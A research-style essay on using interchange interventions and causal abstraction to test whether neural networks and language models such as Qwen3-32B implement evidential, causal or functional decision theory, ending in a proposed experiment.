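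Another way is to write the algorithm as a program and compile it into a network's weights. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, used a compiler called Tracr to build transformers that rank the items in a list. They included these in a benchmark of ten kinds of system with known explanations, and used it to compare more than thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid.

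Six further experiments each used an explanation with a subtle error planted in it. IIA detected only two of the errors. A stricter measure, which can change several variables together and set them to values that ordinary inputs don't produce, detected four. It detected all six once it also disturbed the parts of the system that the explanation left out. A test of a decision theory should also disturb the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. If an explanation says that only certain neurons carry the dependence weights, disturbing neurons that it assigns no role should not change the choice.

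To build known answers for EDT and causal decision theory (CDT), an experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Give two networks the same design and the same inputs: *p*, *k*, and whether the act causes the state or the two have a common cause.
2. Assign separate neurons in each network to the relation, the two dependence weights and the values of the two acts.
3. Train one network on the EDT algorithm and the other on the CDT algorithm, using both ordinary problems and swaps. When there is a common cause, the EDT network should use *p* and 1 − *p* as its weights, while the CDT network should use 0.5 for both acts.
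4. Rotate the activations in each layer by a random amount and undo the rotation just before the next computation. The networks behave as before, but nobody can find the variables by looking at single neurons.
5. Ask someone who doesn't know which network is which to run the search.

In a common-cause problem with *p* = 0.95 and *k* = 8, the EDT network chooses A and the CDT network chooses B. Inserting the weights from a problem with *p* = 0.8 should change only the EDT network's choice, and inserting the relation "the act causes the state" should change only the CDT network's. If the search gives both networks high scores for EDT on such pairs, the experimenter has no reason to trust its result on a language model.

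A third network, trained on the threshold rule, would make the test harder. If the search finds a separate value for each act in that network, those values come from the map rather than the network.

The number of swaps also matters. Méloux and colleagues tested a wrong explanation of their ranking network that failed only when the first item in the list was the smallest. They found that the number of interventions needed to detect the error rose in proportion to how rare such lists were. By the same reasoning, if a network departs from EDT on 1% of swaps, an experimenter needs about 300 random swaps for a 95% chance of seeing at least one departure.

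## Interpreting a partial match, or a match with several algorithms

A network could pass every control in the last section and still agree with the EDT algorithm on only 85% of swaps. That score alone doesn't show whether the network follows EDT everywhere with small errors, or follows it exactly on most problems and uses another rule on the rest.

### Average and worst-case error

The exact condition for a match requires the two sides of its equation to be equal. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, allow the two sides to differ and measure the distance between them. In the same notation, the error for an intervention *i* is

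error(i) = d(τ(Run(N, i)), Run(A, ω(i)))

Here *d* is a distance between states of the algorithm. The algorithm is an approximate abstraction with tolerance α if the error is at most α for every input and every intervention that ω covers. Exact abstraction is the case α = 0.

Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of *d* to researchers, because it depends on which variables matter for their purpose. For expected utility, *d* could be the larger of the errors in the values of the two acts. It could also be 0 when the choices agree and 1 when they differ. Averaging that second distance over all swaps gives the share of failures, which is 1 minus the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

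Beckers and colleagues also define versions that average. One takes the mean error over inputs under the worst intervention, and another measures how often the error exceeds a chosen size. They argue for averaging because a good theory may fail in odd situations that nobody cares about. For example, someone who sets a thermostat to 70°F does not expect the heater to scorch one corner and leave the rest of the room frozen, even if the average temperature is right.

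Newcomb-like problems are also unusual, but this test is about them. Suppose EDT and CDT predict different choices on only 2% of the swaps in a test. A network that follows CDT perfectly then has an average error of only 2% against the EDT algorithm, because easy pairs again inflate the score. The worst-case error is 100% both for this network and for one that follows EDT but fails one swap in a million. Averaging the error within each type of problem and each type of swap, then reporting the worst of those averages, is more informative. The CDT network would have an error of 100% on the swaps where the theories predict different choices, and the other network's error would stay close to 0 unless its one failure fell in a very small group.

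### Close calls

Comparing choices also hides how close each choice was. With *p* = 0.95 and *k* = 8, EDT values A at 9.5 and B at 8.5, so an error of less than 1 in the difference doesn't change the choice. The difference is 20*p* − 10 − *k*, so a network that used 0.91 instead of 0.95 would still value A 0.2 higher than B. At *p* = 0.904, A's value is only 0.08 higher, and an error of 0.1 in the difference can change the choice. In general, if neither value is off by more than α, the network makes the same choice as the algorithm whenever the algorithm's two values differ by more than 2α.

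IIA depends on how many of the test's swaps leave two actions with nearly equal expected values. For example, a network might follow EDT but add 0.2 to the difference between those values or subtract 0.2 from it, with equal probability. If the values always differ by at least 1, the network scores 100%. If they differ by less than 0.2 in half of the swaps, the error changes its choice in half of those, and it scores 75%. But a test with only large differences is too lenient, since a network that stores *p* very roughly could pass it.

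Experimenters can report IIA separately for narrow and wide margins, or compare a graded measure instead of the choice. Muratore and Mathis use the probabilities a model gives to a fixed list of answers. If a model gives "C" a probability of 0.70 and the three other options 0.05 each, the list totals 0.85, and "C" has 82% of that. The total is also worth checking, because a swap that moves probability away from every answer on the list may only have disrupted the model.

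The experimenter could check whether the network's odds of choosing A over B after each swap rise with EDT's predicted difference in value between A and B. EDT doesn't specify how fast the odds should rise, so this tests only whether they are in the right order.

### Swapping several variables at once

Individual variables can score high even when the algorithm as a whole matches poorly. Suppose three variables each pass 95% of the swaps that change them alone. If their failures are independent, all three work together in 0.95³ ≈ 86% of joint swaps. For the EDT algorithm's ten intermediate variables, the figure is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%. The true figure could be lower, and only joint swaps can measure it, because variables that pass every individual swap can fail together, as in the majority vote described earlier.

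For this reason, Beckers and colleagues allow interventions on any set of variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines a match so that it must hold when several separate groups of variables are swapped at once.

In the scaled-down Newcomb's problem, a joint swap can reveal what single swaps miss. In the base input, A is worth 9.5 and B is worth 8.5. Inserting a weight of 0.9 for A lowers its value to 9, still above B's 8.5. Inserting a weight of 0.12 for B raises its value to 9.2, still below A's 9.5. EDT chooses A after either swap, and so would a network that ignored both weights. When both swaps are made at once, A is worth 9 and B is worth 9.2, so EDT switches to B.

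An experiment in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) illustrates how much joint swaps can matter. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping only 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test copied a random selection of those units from one image's run into another's, in both the full and the simplified network, and compared the answers. The best simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

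### Sorting inputs by where the match fails

Failures can show which inputs a candidate algorithm describes. When Pîslar and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small adds three numbers, they found the numbers stored separately in the early layers and only the complete sum in the last. In the layers between, every algorithm that computed a partial sum was only partly accurate. They concluded that the same layer represents different quantities for different inputs, so they divided the inputs among several algorithms.

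Their method draws a graph for each candidate algorithm, with inputs as points. The link between two inputs records whether neither, one or both of the swaps between them give the output the candidate predicts. The method then assigns to each candidate as many inputs as it can while keeping interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above a chosen level, starting with the best-connected inputs. It assigns any leftover inputs to the trivial algorithm, which stores the final answer and outputs it. The strength of the explanation is the share of inputs assigned to the nontrivial candidates.

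Pîslar and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small on 64 logic problems such as "not (not X and Y)". The network could work out the bracket first or convert the problem to "X or not Y". When the required IIA was 100%, no single candidate algorithm covered more than about half of the problems, but one pair of candidates covered 75% and another covered 88%. When the required IIA was 80%, every candidate covered all 64 problems on its own, so the results gave no reason to prefer one explanation over another.

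Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, start with one candidate and use its failures to improve it:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a map for the candidate's variable, for example with distributed alignment search.
3. Link two inputs if the swaps in both directions give the predicted result, and collect a "bucket" of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.
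4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs in, and see what distinguishes the buckets.

Li and colleagues tried this on a GPT-2 small trained to compute "(a and b) or c". They began with a candidate that had only one variable, the final answer, and found a place in layer 7 where it reached an IIA of 0.78. In the bucket where the candidate worked, "a and b" was always false. The answer then equals c, so activations that hold only c can be mistaken for activations that hold the answer. They added "a and b" to the candidate and repeated the procedure, which recovered the whole formula. They concluded that the network does not use "(a or c) and (b or c)", although that formula always gives the same answer.

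Li and colleagues also used the method to find a clear boundary in the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The task was to retrieve an item from one of ten groups in a prompt, and the candidate algorithm looked up the item by its group's position. Only 24% of pairs were linked, and the failures were concentrated in the middle of the list. When Li and colleagues kept only the first three groups and the last, IIA was 90%. It rose to 98% when they used a classifier to draw the boundary from the model's internal features.

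High accuracy inside a bucket can mean very little, though. Li and colleagues tried to locate the variable for a city's language in Llama 3.1 8B. IIA was only 14.3% overall, but about 98% in two buckets, one mostly of English-speaking cities and the other mostly of Spanish-speaking ones. Replacing "English" with "English" should change nothing, so a map that captured nothing relevant could also do well there. Li and colleagues add that their candidates mostly had a single variable, and that large buckets may be hard to find when several variables interact. Calculating expected utility involves several interacting variables.

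### A network that mixes evidential and causal reasoning

Suppose a network faces 100 problems in which a predictor simulates its choice and 100 in which a lesion causes both the act and the state. The network uses *p* and 1 − *p* as its weights in the predictor problems, as EDT does, and 0.5 for both acts in the lesion problems, as CDT does. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every *p* is above 0.9 and every *k* is between 2 and 8. EDT then chooses A after any swap of the weights, and CDT chooses B.

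| Base | Source of the weights | Network | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictor** | Predictor | A | A | B |
| **Predictor** | Lesion | B | A | B |
| **Lesion** | Predictor | A | A | B |
| **Lesion** | Lesion | B | A | B |

Each theory has an IIA of 50%, which looks like guessing. Pîslar and colleagues' method would assign the predictor problems to EDT and the lesion problems to CDT, and explain all 200 problems with perfect accuracy. If Li and colleagues' method started with EDT, it would link only pairs of predictor problems, which are about a quarter of all pairs. The classifier could then separate the buckets by whether the story has a predictor.

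But this network may be using one rule, with a variable that both candidates lacked, rather than mixing two theories. Like the network, FDT uses the correlation only in the predictor problems, so it predicts the network's choice in all four rows.

In the middle rows, weights from one kind of problem have the expected effect in the other, so the network apparently uses the same later steps for both. Pîslar and colleagues' method would not detect this because it only scores swaps between inputs that it assigns to the same candidate.

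The network might also choose its rule by topic, using EDT for boxes and CDT for medicine. To check, an experimenter could write a story in which the predictor fills the boxes according to a gene that influences the choice, and a medical story in which a clinic's computer simulates the patient's decision. FDT should treat the gene like the lesion and the simulation like Newcomb's predictor. A network that goes by topic would do the reverse. The test would also need swaps that change the choice within each bucket, such as inserting *p* = 0.8 into a predictor problem with *k* = 8. Without such swaps, the EDT bucket would be as uninformative as the bucket of English-speaking cities.

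The network might also blend both rules in every calculation. Suppose it weights each state by 70% of EDT's probability plus 30% of CDT's. At *p* = 0.95, the good state gets a weight of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815 for A and 0.185 for B. Before adding *k*, A is ahead by 6.3, so the network chooses A when *k* is below 6.3. The threshold is 9 for EDT and 0 for CDT. Sorting the problems would therefore put many with a small *k* in an EDT group and many with a large *k* in a CDT group, even though the network uses the same calculation for all of them. If the boundary between the groups depends on the size of a payoff and moves with *p* (to 4.2 at *p* = 0.8), the network is probably blending the rules. If the boundary depends on the causal story, the network is more likely to be switching between them.

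### When several algorithms match perfectly

Even a score of 100% doesn't show that a candidate algorithm is the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logic tasks such as XOR, which returns true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough that the researchers could check every way of matching groups of neurons to an algorithm's variables. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 matches with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

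As the width of the layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. These matches didn't use rotations or any other re-coding of the layers, so limiting the power of the re-coding would not remove them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes this kind of ambiguity to overdetermination, meaning that a network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the same behaviour, and recommends richer and more targeted interventions. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number of matches, at least up to four tasks. By analogy, requiring one explanation to cover boxes, twins and medical cases might rule out some rivals, although nobody has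 shown this for decisions.

One reply is that it doesn't matter which explanation we pick if they all predict and control the network equally well. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. Similarly, in the twin prisoner's dilemma, updateless EDT and FDT predict the same result for every swap considered earlier. The reply is much weaker if EDT and CDT both match a network on problems where the act causes the state. They are equally useful on those problems, but they give different predictions when the network plays against its twin.

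The choice of explanation can also depend on the analyst. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from Méloux and colleagues' result, varies seven of the analyst's choices, and traces their effect through to a statement for regulators. An experimenter who finds a match for EDT should at least report which other algorithms they tried and which of those also passed.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

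*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying that algorithm. The method makes variants of each network by changing parts that have no role in the task, which should leave the algorithm intact. It then measures how well a linear map can convert one network's hidden activations into another's.

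If the two networks share an algorithm, each should resemble the other about as much as it resembles its own variants, so its own variant should be the closer match in about half of comparisons. If the algorithms differ, its own variant should almost always be closer. Sun and Toneva turn these results into a score called congruity, which is 1 for an even split and 0 when the variant is always closer.

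The method was checked on six programs that test whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. Each program was used to make 100 networks, and networks made from the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting and counting programs. On the task of naming who receives something, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier research that found the two families use different circuits.

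The method could help explain what changed when researchers trained Kimi K2.6 towards CDT. If congruity between the original and trained models is high on decision problems, training probably left most of the calculation unchanged. But Sun and Toneva's guarantees assume that the two networks give similar outputs, so the comparison would work best on problems where training did not change Kimi's choice. The comparison also requires knowing which parts of each network are irrelevant to the task. High congruity would not show which algorithm the two models share.

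### Confidence bounds on a score

IIA also has ordinary sampling error, because experimenters can only try some of the possible swaps. Asiaee treats the score as an average over a stated population of inputs and interventions, and calculates bounds for it. If the experimenter fixes the number of swaps in advance, a standard inequality gives the number needed for a margin of error ε and a probability δ of being wrong:

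n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, this is 738 swaps. For 1 percentage point, it is about 18,400.

The formula no longer applies if the experimenter keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which give a range for the true score after every swap, with a 95% chance that all the ranges contain it. In an efficient version, each possible true score has an imaginary gambler, who starts with $1 and bets against that score on terms that would be fair if it were correct. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the experimenter rules out any score whose gambler reaches it. In the digit experiment with 10% swaps, this version needed 64 tests to certify that the best simplified network agreed with the original at least 90% of the time, while a simpler confidence sequence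 needed 1,141.

If an experimenter tests three decision theories at 26 layers and picks the highest of the 78 scores, that score is likely to be partly luck. Correcting for this by dividing the 5% chance of error among all 78 scores raises the number of swaps needed for each from 738 to about 1,610. To compare EDT with CDT, the experimenter should test both on the same swaps and put bounds on the difference between their scores, which usually varies less than the two separate scores.

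Such bounds apply only to the population of swaps and the measure that the experimenter chose. When Asiaee swapped each unit in a digit network with 50% probability, the score was 0.674 when based on matching answers and 0.578 when based on the probabilities of all the answers. Their confidence intervals didn't overlap.

The swaps that separate EDT from CDT therefore need their own bound. If the experimenter decides in advance to test 200 of them and the network passes all 200, the true score on such swaps is at least 98.5%, with 95% confidence.

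Asiaee distinguishes estimating a score from identifying the causal structure behind it, and the bounds help only with the estimate. The bounds could be as tight for a parasite feature like those Sutter and colleagues constructed, or for each of the 159 matches in the XOR network, as for a real dependence weight. More swaps of the same kind would narrow the bounds but wouldn't show which explanation is right, because all of these explanations share the same score.

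## What has been tried on networks that make decisions

Nobody appears to have published a test that uses interchange interventions to tell rival decision theories apart. Brief searches of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found none, though they could have missed one. Several studies apply parts of the procedure to other problems. For example, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) uses interchange interventions to test a causal model of how a language model tracks what someone believes. An agent has to do something similar to predict its twin, but tracking beliefs doesn't require comparing the payoffs of different acts.

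### Rival algorithms that give the same answers

*Interpretability at Scale* comes closest to the comparison that a test of decision theories needs. It compares four candidate algorithms for how Alpaca solves a price-bracket task. All four answer every prompt correctly, so only interventions could distinguish them.

Two of the four algorithms store true-or-false variables. The first records whether the amount is above the lower bound, and its best interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 0.90. The second also records whether the amount is below the upper bound, and it reached 0.86. Both can be right, because the first is a less detailed version of the second. The other two algorithms matched poorly.

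The researchers then checked whether the match held on other prompts. They trained an alignment map for the lower-bound algorithm on the bracket from $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on the bracket from $2.51 to $5.51. They tested the algorithm with both bounds by putting irrelevant text before the question and, in a separate test, by asking for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

| Test prompts | Best IIA | Alpaca's accuracy |
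|---|---|---|
| **Original task, both bounds** | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| **New bracket, lower bound only** | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Irrelevant text first** | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| **"True" or "False"** | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| **Only prompts that Alpaca gets wrong** | 0.71 | 0 |

With the new answer words, the match weakened mainly in the top layers at the last token, where the model turns its result into a word. The last row suggests that Alpaca often uses the same variables even when it answers wrongly.

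The same search on a network with random weights produced an IIA of up to 0.69, barely above the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer. The search could also find directions that made the random network more likely to output "dog" or "give". In the transfer tests on new prompts, this network's IIA fell to zero, which showed that the earlier match had arisen by chance.

A decision theorist could copy most of this design, but the price task doesn't involve a decision. It has a correct answer, and none of the four algorithms weighs a payoff by a probability. The transfer is also modest compared with moving from Newcomb's problem to the twin prisoner's dilemma, since every version of the price task involves judging whether a number lies between two others.

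Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, studied a case in which the obvious algorithm looked right until they intervened. They trained three small transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B, where D gives the digit's position, counting from 0 on the right. The formula is

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For N = 255, B = 10 and D = 1, dividing 255 by 10 and rounding down gives 25, and dividing 25 by 10 leaves a remainder of 5, which is the tens digit. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that were absent from training.

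Linear probes recovered the formula's intermediate results at the token for D. They predicted B^D almost perfectly and accounted for 96% of the variation in the quotient, N / B^D. A linear function of N, B and D accounted for only 25% of the variation in B^D and 50% of that in the quotient. On their own, these results would suggest that the network works through the formula step by step and passes the quotient to the tokens where it writes the answer.

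Darade and Thorat tested this by replacing what the answer tokens read from the D token with what they read there in another run. Suppose the other run has N = 375, where the quotient rounds down to 37 and the digit is 7. If the answer tokens read the quotient, the output should change from 5 to 7. But when the two runs differed only in N or only in B, the networks always kept their original answer. When the runs differed only in D, they switched to the other run's answer 99.84% of the time. The answer tokens were therefore reading D, even though the quotient was available in the same place.

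The quotient was already fairly easy to recover before training, so some of the probes' success didn't come from learning. Darade and Thorat also searched for the connections the networks needed and found that about a fifth of them were enough for 93.4% accuracy. These connections carried N, B and D to the answer tokens by mostly separate routes, but Darade and Thorat didn't trace what happens after that. The networks may still compute the formula at the answer tokens, so the result rules out one way of computing it but leaves the algorithm unknown.

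The same thing could happen with expected utility. Suppose a prompt states *p* before *k*, and a probe recovers the value of act A from the token that states *k*. The probe would give the same result whether the final token reads that value there or reads only *k*. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter can take a base with *p* = 0.95 and *k* = 8 and replace only what the final token reads from the *k* token, using a source with *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 8. If the final token reads the value of A there, conditional expected utility gives 8 for A against 8.5 for B, and the choice should change to B. If it reads only *k*, the choice should not change.

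### Networks that choose

Other studies intervene on choices without testing a candidate algorithm. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Yan and Griffiths compared the risk preferences a model showed in its behaviour with its activations, and derived a direction that links the two. Adding this direction to the activations changed the model's risky choices, its perception of risk and what it wrote about risk. It gave substantially more control than a direction computed from contrasting pairs of prompts.

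Suppose a model prefers a 50% chance of $110 to a certain $50, and steering makes it take the $50. The steering might have lowered the probability the model uses from 0.5 to 0.4, which makes the gamble worth $44 on average. It might instead have made the model value additional dollars less, or made it more likely to output the word "safe". To tell these apart, an experimenter would need to write an algorithm with separate variables for probability and utility and swap their values one at a time. A change in caution is also weak evidence about whether the model follows EDT or CDT, because the two theories can use the same utilities and differ only in their probabilities.

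*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* does something similar for preferences about time in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The researchers supplied answers favouring the short or the long term, trained a probe to separate the resulting activations, and steered the model along the probe's direction. Steering had large effects both ways, and they tested it on new choices, including a different task about money. A direction learned from answers that the model didn't choose can therefore affect its later choices.

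Studies of game-playing networks examine a different part of decision-making, how a network represents what happens next. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, by copying activations from a slightly altered position into the original one, square by square. In some positions, copying the activations for the square where the player's following move would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of the current move. A probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions with a single best line. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found internal plans in a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and could redirect the agent by changing those plans.

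This is good evidence that networks can learn to look ahead and use the result, but it doesn't show that they compute an expected utility for each option. These games can't distinguish between the decision theories, because a move affects the board only through what it causes. EDT, CDT and FDT all give the same weights, so no two positions form a discriminating pair.

### Probes for EDT-style and CDT-style answers

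The work closest in subject is an exploratory 2026 project that looked for EDT and CDT inside Qwen3-32B. *Activation Space Viewer* displays the project's data, which come from 350 pairs of prewritten answers, with one EDT-style and one CDT-style answer in each pair. The pairs cover versions of Newcomb's problem, related problems such as the smoking lesion, and controls on which the two theories agree, such as the ultimatum game. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the viewer's code and commentary, but the activations and probe results are real.

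The researchers ran the model on each prompt twice, once with each answer attached as if the model had written it. At ten points in the network, they recorded the 5,120 activations at the answer's last token. They then used a linear probe to classify the answer's style from these activations. According to *Layer Evolution Viewer*, from layer 40 onwards the probe was 100% accurate on validation data.

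The probe's success may show only that the model can tell two texts apart. If one answer ends "so I take only the opaque box" and the other ends "so I take both", later layers need to represent the difference to continue the text sensibly. They would do this whether the network followed EDT, followed CDT or picked at random. *Activation Projection Explainer*, which describes the method, emphasises that the model never answers freely. It also reports that the probe beats chance even at layer 0, where the activations hold only the last token. This happens because the two kinds of answer often end in different tokens, and the probe learns which endings go with which theory.

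The average activations for the two styles move apart with depth, from a distance of 0.4 at layer 0 to about 145 at layer 63, and the explainer treats later layers as more promising for this reason. But each layer adds its output to a running total, so activations tend to grow with depth whatever they represent. When the network rescales them just before producing a word, the distance drops to 9.1. The greater distance in later layers could reflect a better representation of the two theories, but it could also reflect larger activations and a bigger difference in which words are likely to come next.

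The 350 pairs come from 70 scenarios, an average of five pairs each. If versions of one scenario fall in both the training and the validation data, the probe may also benefit from familiar phrasing. A stricter test would train the probe on stories about boxes, test it on medical stories, and use answers that end in the same words, such as "that is my choice".

Steering could show whether the direction affects choices. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the project's index page, lists activation steering and fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B among its follow-up work but gives no results for either. Even a large effect would not show whether the direction represents "EDT" or "take one box", because steering along either kind of direction could make the model take one box.

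The scaled-down Newcomb's problem can help distinguish steering that makes a model use EDT's weights from steering that only makes A more likely. A model that follows CDT chooses B in two problems where a common cause links the act and the state, with *k* = 8 in both and *p* = 0.95 in one and 0.8 in the other. If steering makes the model use EDT's weights, it should switch to A when *p* = 0.95 but not when *p* = 0.8. If steering only makes A more likely, there is no reason for the switch to depend on *p* in this way.

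### A feasible experiment

Qwen3-32B would be a reasonable model for a full test because its weights are public and researchers have already found directions in it that influence choices. The task could be a set of short stories based on the scaled-down Newcomb's problem. Each story first describes how the act and the state are related, then gives *p* and *k*, and ends with a question that the model must answer with one letter and no written reasoning. In some stories the act causes the good state, in some a gene influences both, and in others a computer has predicted the choice by running the same model on the same prompt. The letters for the two acts should vary, and half the stories should use the mirror-image payoffs described earlier, so that a preference for one answer isn't mistaken for a decision rule.

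Before examining the network's internals, the experimenter should check that its choices change with *p* and *k*. The models in *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* took one box and chose to smoke, as FDT recommends, but they could have learned these answers from discussions of the two problems. If Qwen always chooses A when a story mentions a predictor, even when *p* is 0.55 and *k* is 8, it isn't computing any of the three expected utilities, and there are no dependence weights to find.

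That outcome is quite possible if the model doesn't reason in writing, because weighing *p* against *k* takes several steps of arithmetic. The experimenter would then have to let the model reason in text and use the method of swapping numbers in fixed reasoning.

If the choices respond, the candidates should include EDT, CDT, the graph-surgery version of FDT, the threshold rule, and a rule that chooses A whenever there is a predictor. The main intervention replaces *p* = 0.95 with *p* = 0.8 and keeps *k* at 8. The table gives the choice before and after.

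| Relation in the story | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The act causes the state** | A, then B | A, then B | A, then B |
| **A predictor runs the same model** | A, then B | B, then B | A, then B |
| **A gene influences both** | A, then B | B, then B | B, then B |

The top row is a positive control. If the choice doesn't change there, the experimenter has probably not found *p*, and the other rows are uninformative. A second test is to swap the relation. Changing it from "gene" to "predictor" should change only FDT's choice, from B to A.

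Evidence that a network implements EDT would be a change in all three rows and no change when the relation is swapped, provided that swapping it does change the network's answer to a question about what causes what. Choosing B in the gene stories at *p* = 0.95 would be evidence against EDT.

CDT predicts that *p* matters only when the act causes the state, and that replacing this causal link with a gene changes A to B. Any reliable effect of *p* in the other two kinds of story would be evidence against the model implementing CDT, unless the model assigns some probability to being the predictor's simulation.

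If the network implements FDT, *p* should affect its choice in the predictor stories but not in the gene stories. An effect in both would favour EDT, and an effect in neither would favour CDT. None of these patterns shows that the network computes a separate value for each act, so the experimenter would also need the swaps of single values that distinguish expected utility from the threshold rule.

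Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, too many to search at every token. An experimenter could first patch every eighth layer, plus the last, at four tokens, for a total of 36 places. The four tokens would be the ends of the phrases that give the relation, *p*, and *k*, and the token just before the answer. The experimenter would then train rotations at the most promising places, choose one for each variable, and measure IIA on stories not used in the search. Picking the best of 36 places for three theories means comparing 108 scores. By the formula given earlier, a margin of 5 percentage points would require about 1,670 swaps per score.

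The two studies of rival algorithms suggest further checks. As in the price-bracket study, the map should still work when the answer words change, and it should fail on a copy of the network with random weights. Darade and Thorat's method can test whether the answer token depends on a value or only on one of the quantities used to compute it. The experimenter should also run the search on networks whose algorithm is already known. These could be copies of Qwen, each trained to implement a different decision theory with the method Geiger and colleagues developed for installing a chosen algorithm.

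Comparing the model before and after training would make the test more informative. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports an experiment on Kimi K2.6 in which training used 35,840 responses and changed only a small set of added weights. Before training, when Kimi didn't name CDT as the correct theory, it mostly favoured FDT or a closely related theory over EDT. If Qwen behaved the same way and training changed its dependence weights, the row for predictors should change from "A, then B" to "B, then B", and the other two rows should stay the same.

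Other changes would produce different results. If training gave the model a general preference for the act that resembles defection, the model would choose B even when the act causes the state, whatever the value of *p*. If training made the model treat a predictor like a gene, inserting the original model's activations for "predictor" into the trained model should bring back A. This test assumes that both models encode the relation in the same way. To check this, the experimenter can insert the original model's activations for "the act causes the state" into the trained model in a gene story with *p* = 0.95, which should change its choice from B to A.

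Training can also change a model in ways unrelated to decision theory, so the experiment needs a second trained copy. It would train on the same prompts for the same number of steps, but its responses would be scored as if the twin had made the same choice. Cooperation then scores 1 and defection 0, so this copy should learn to cooperate. Any change that appears in both copies can't be evidence of a move towards CDT.
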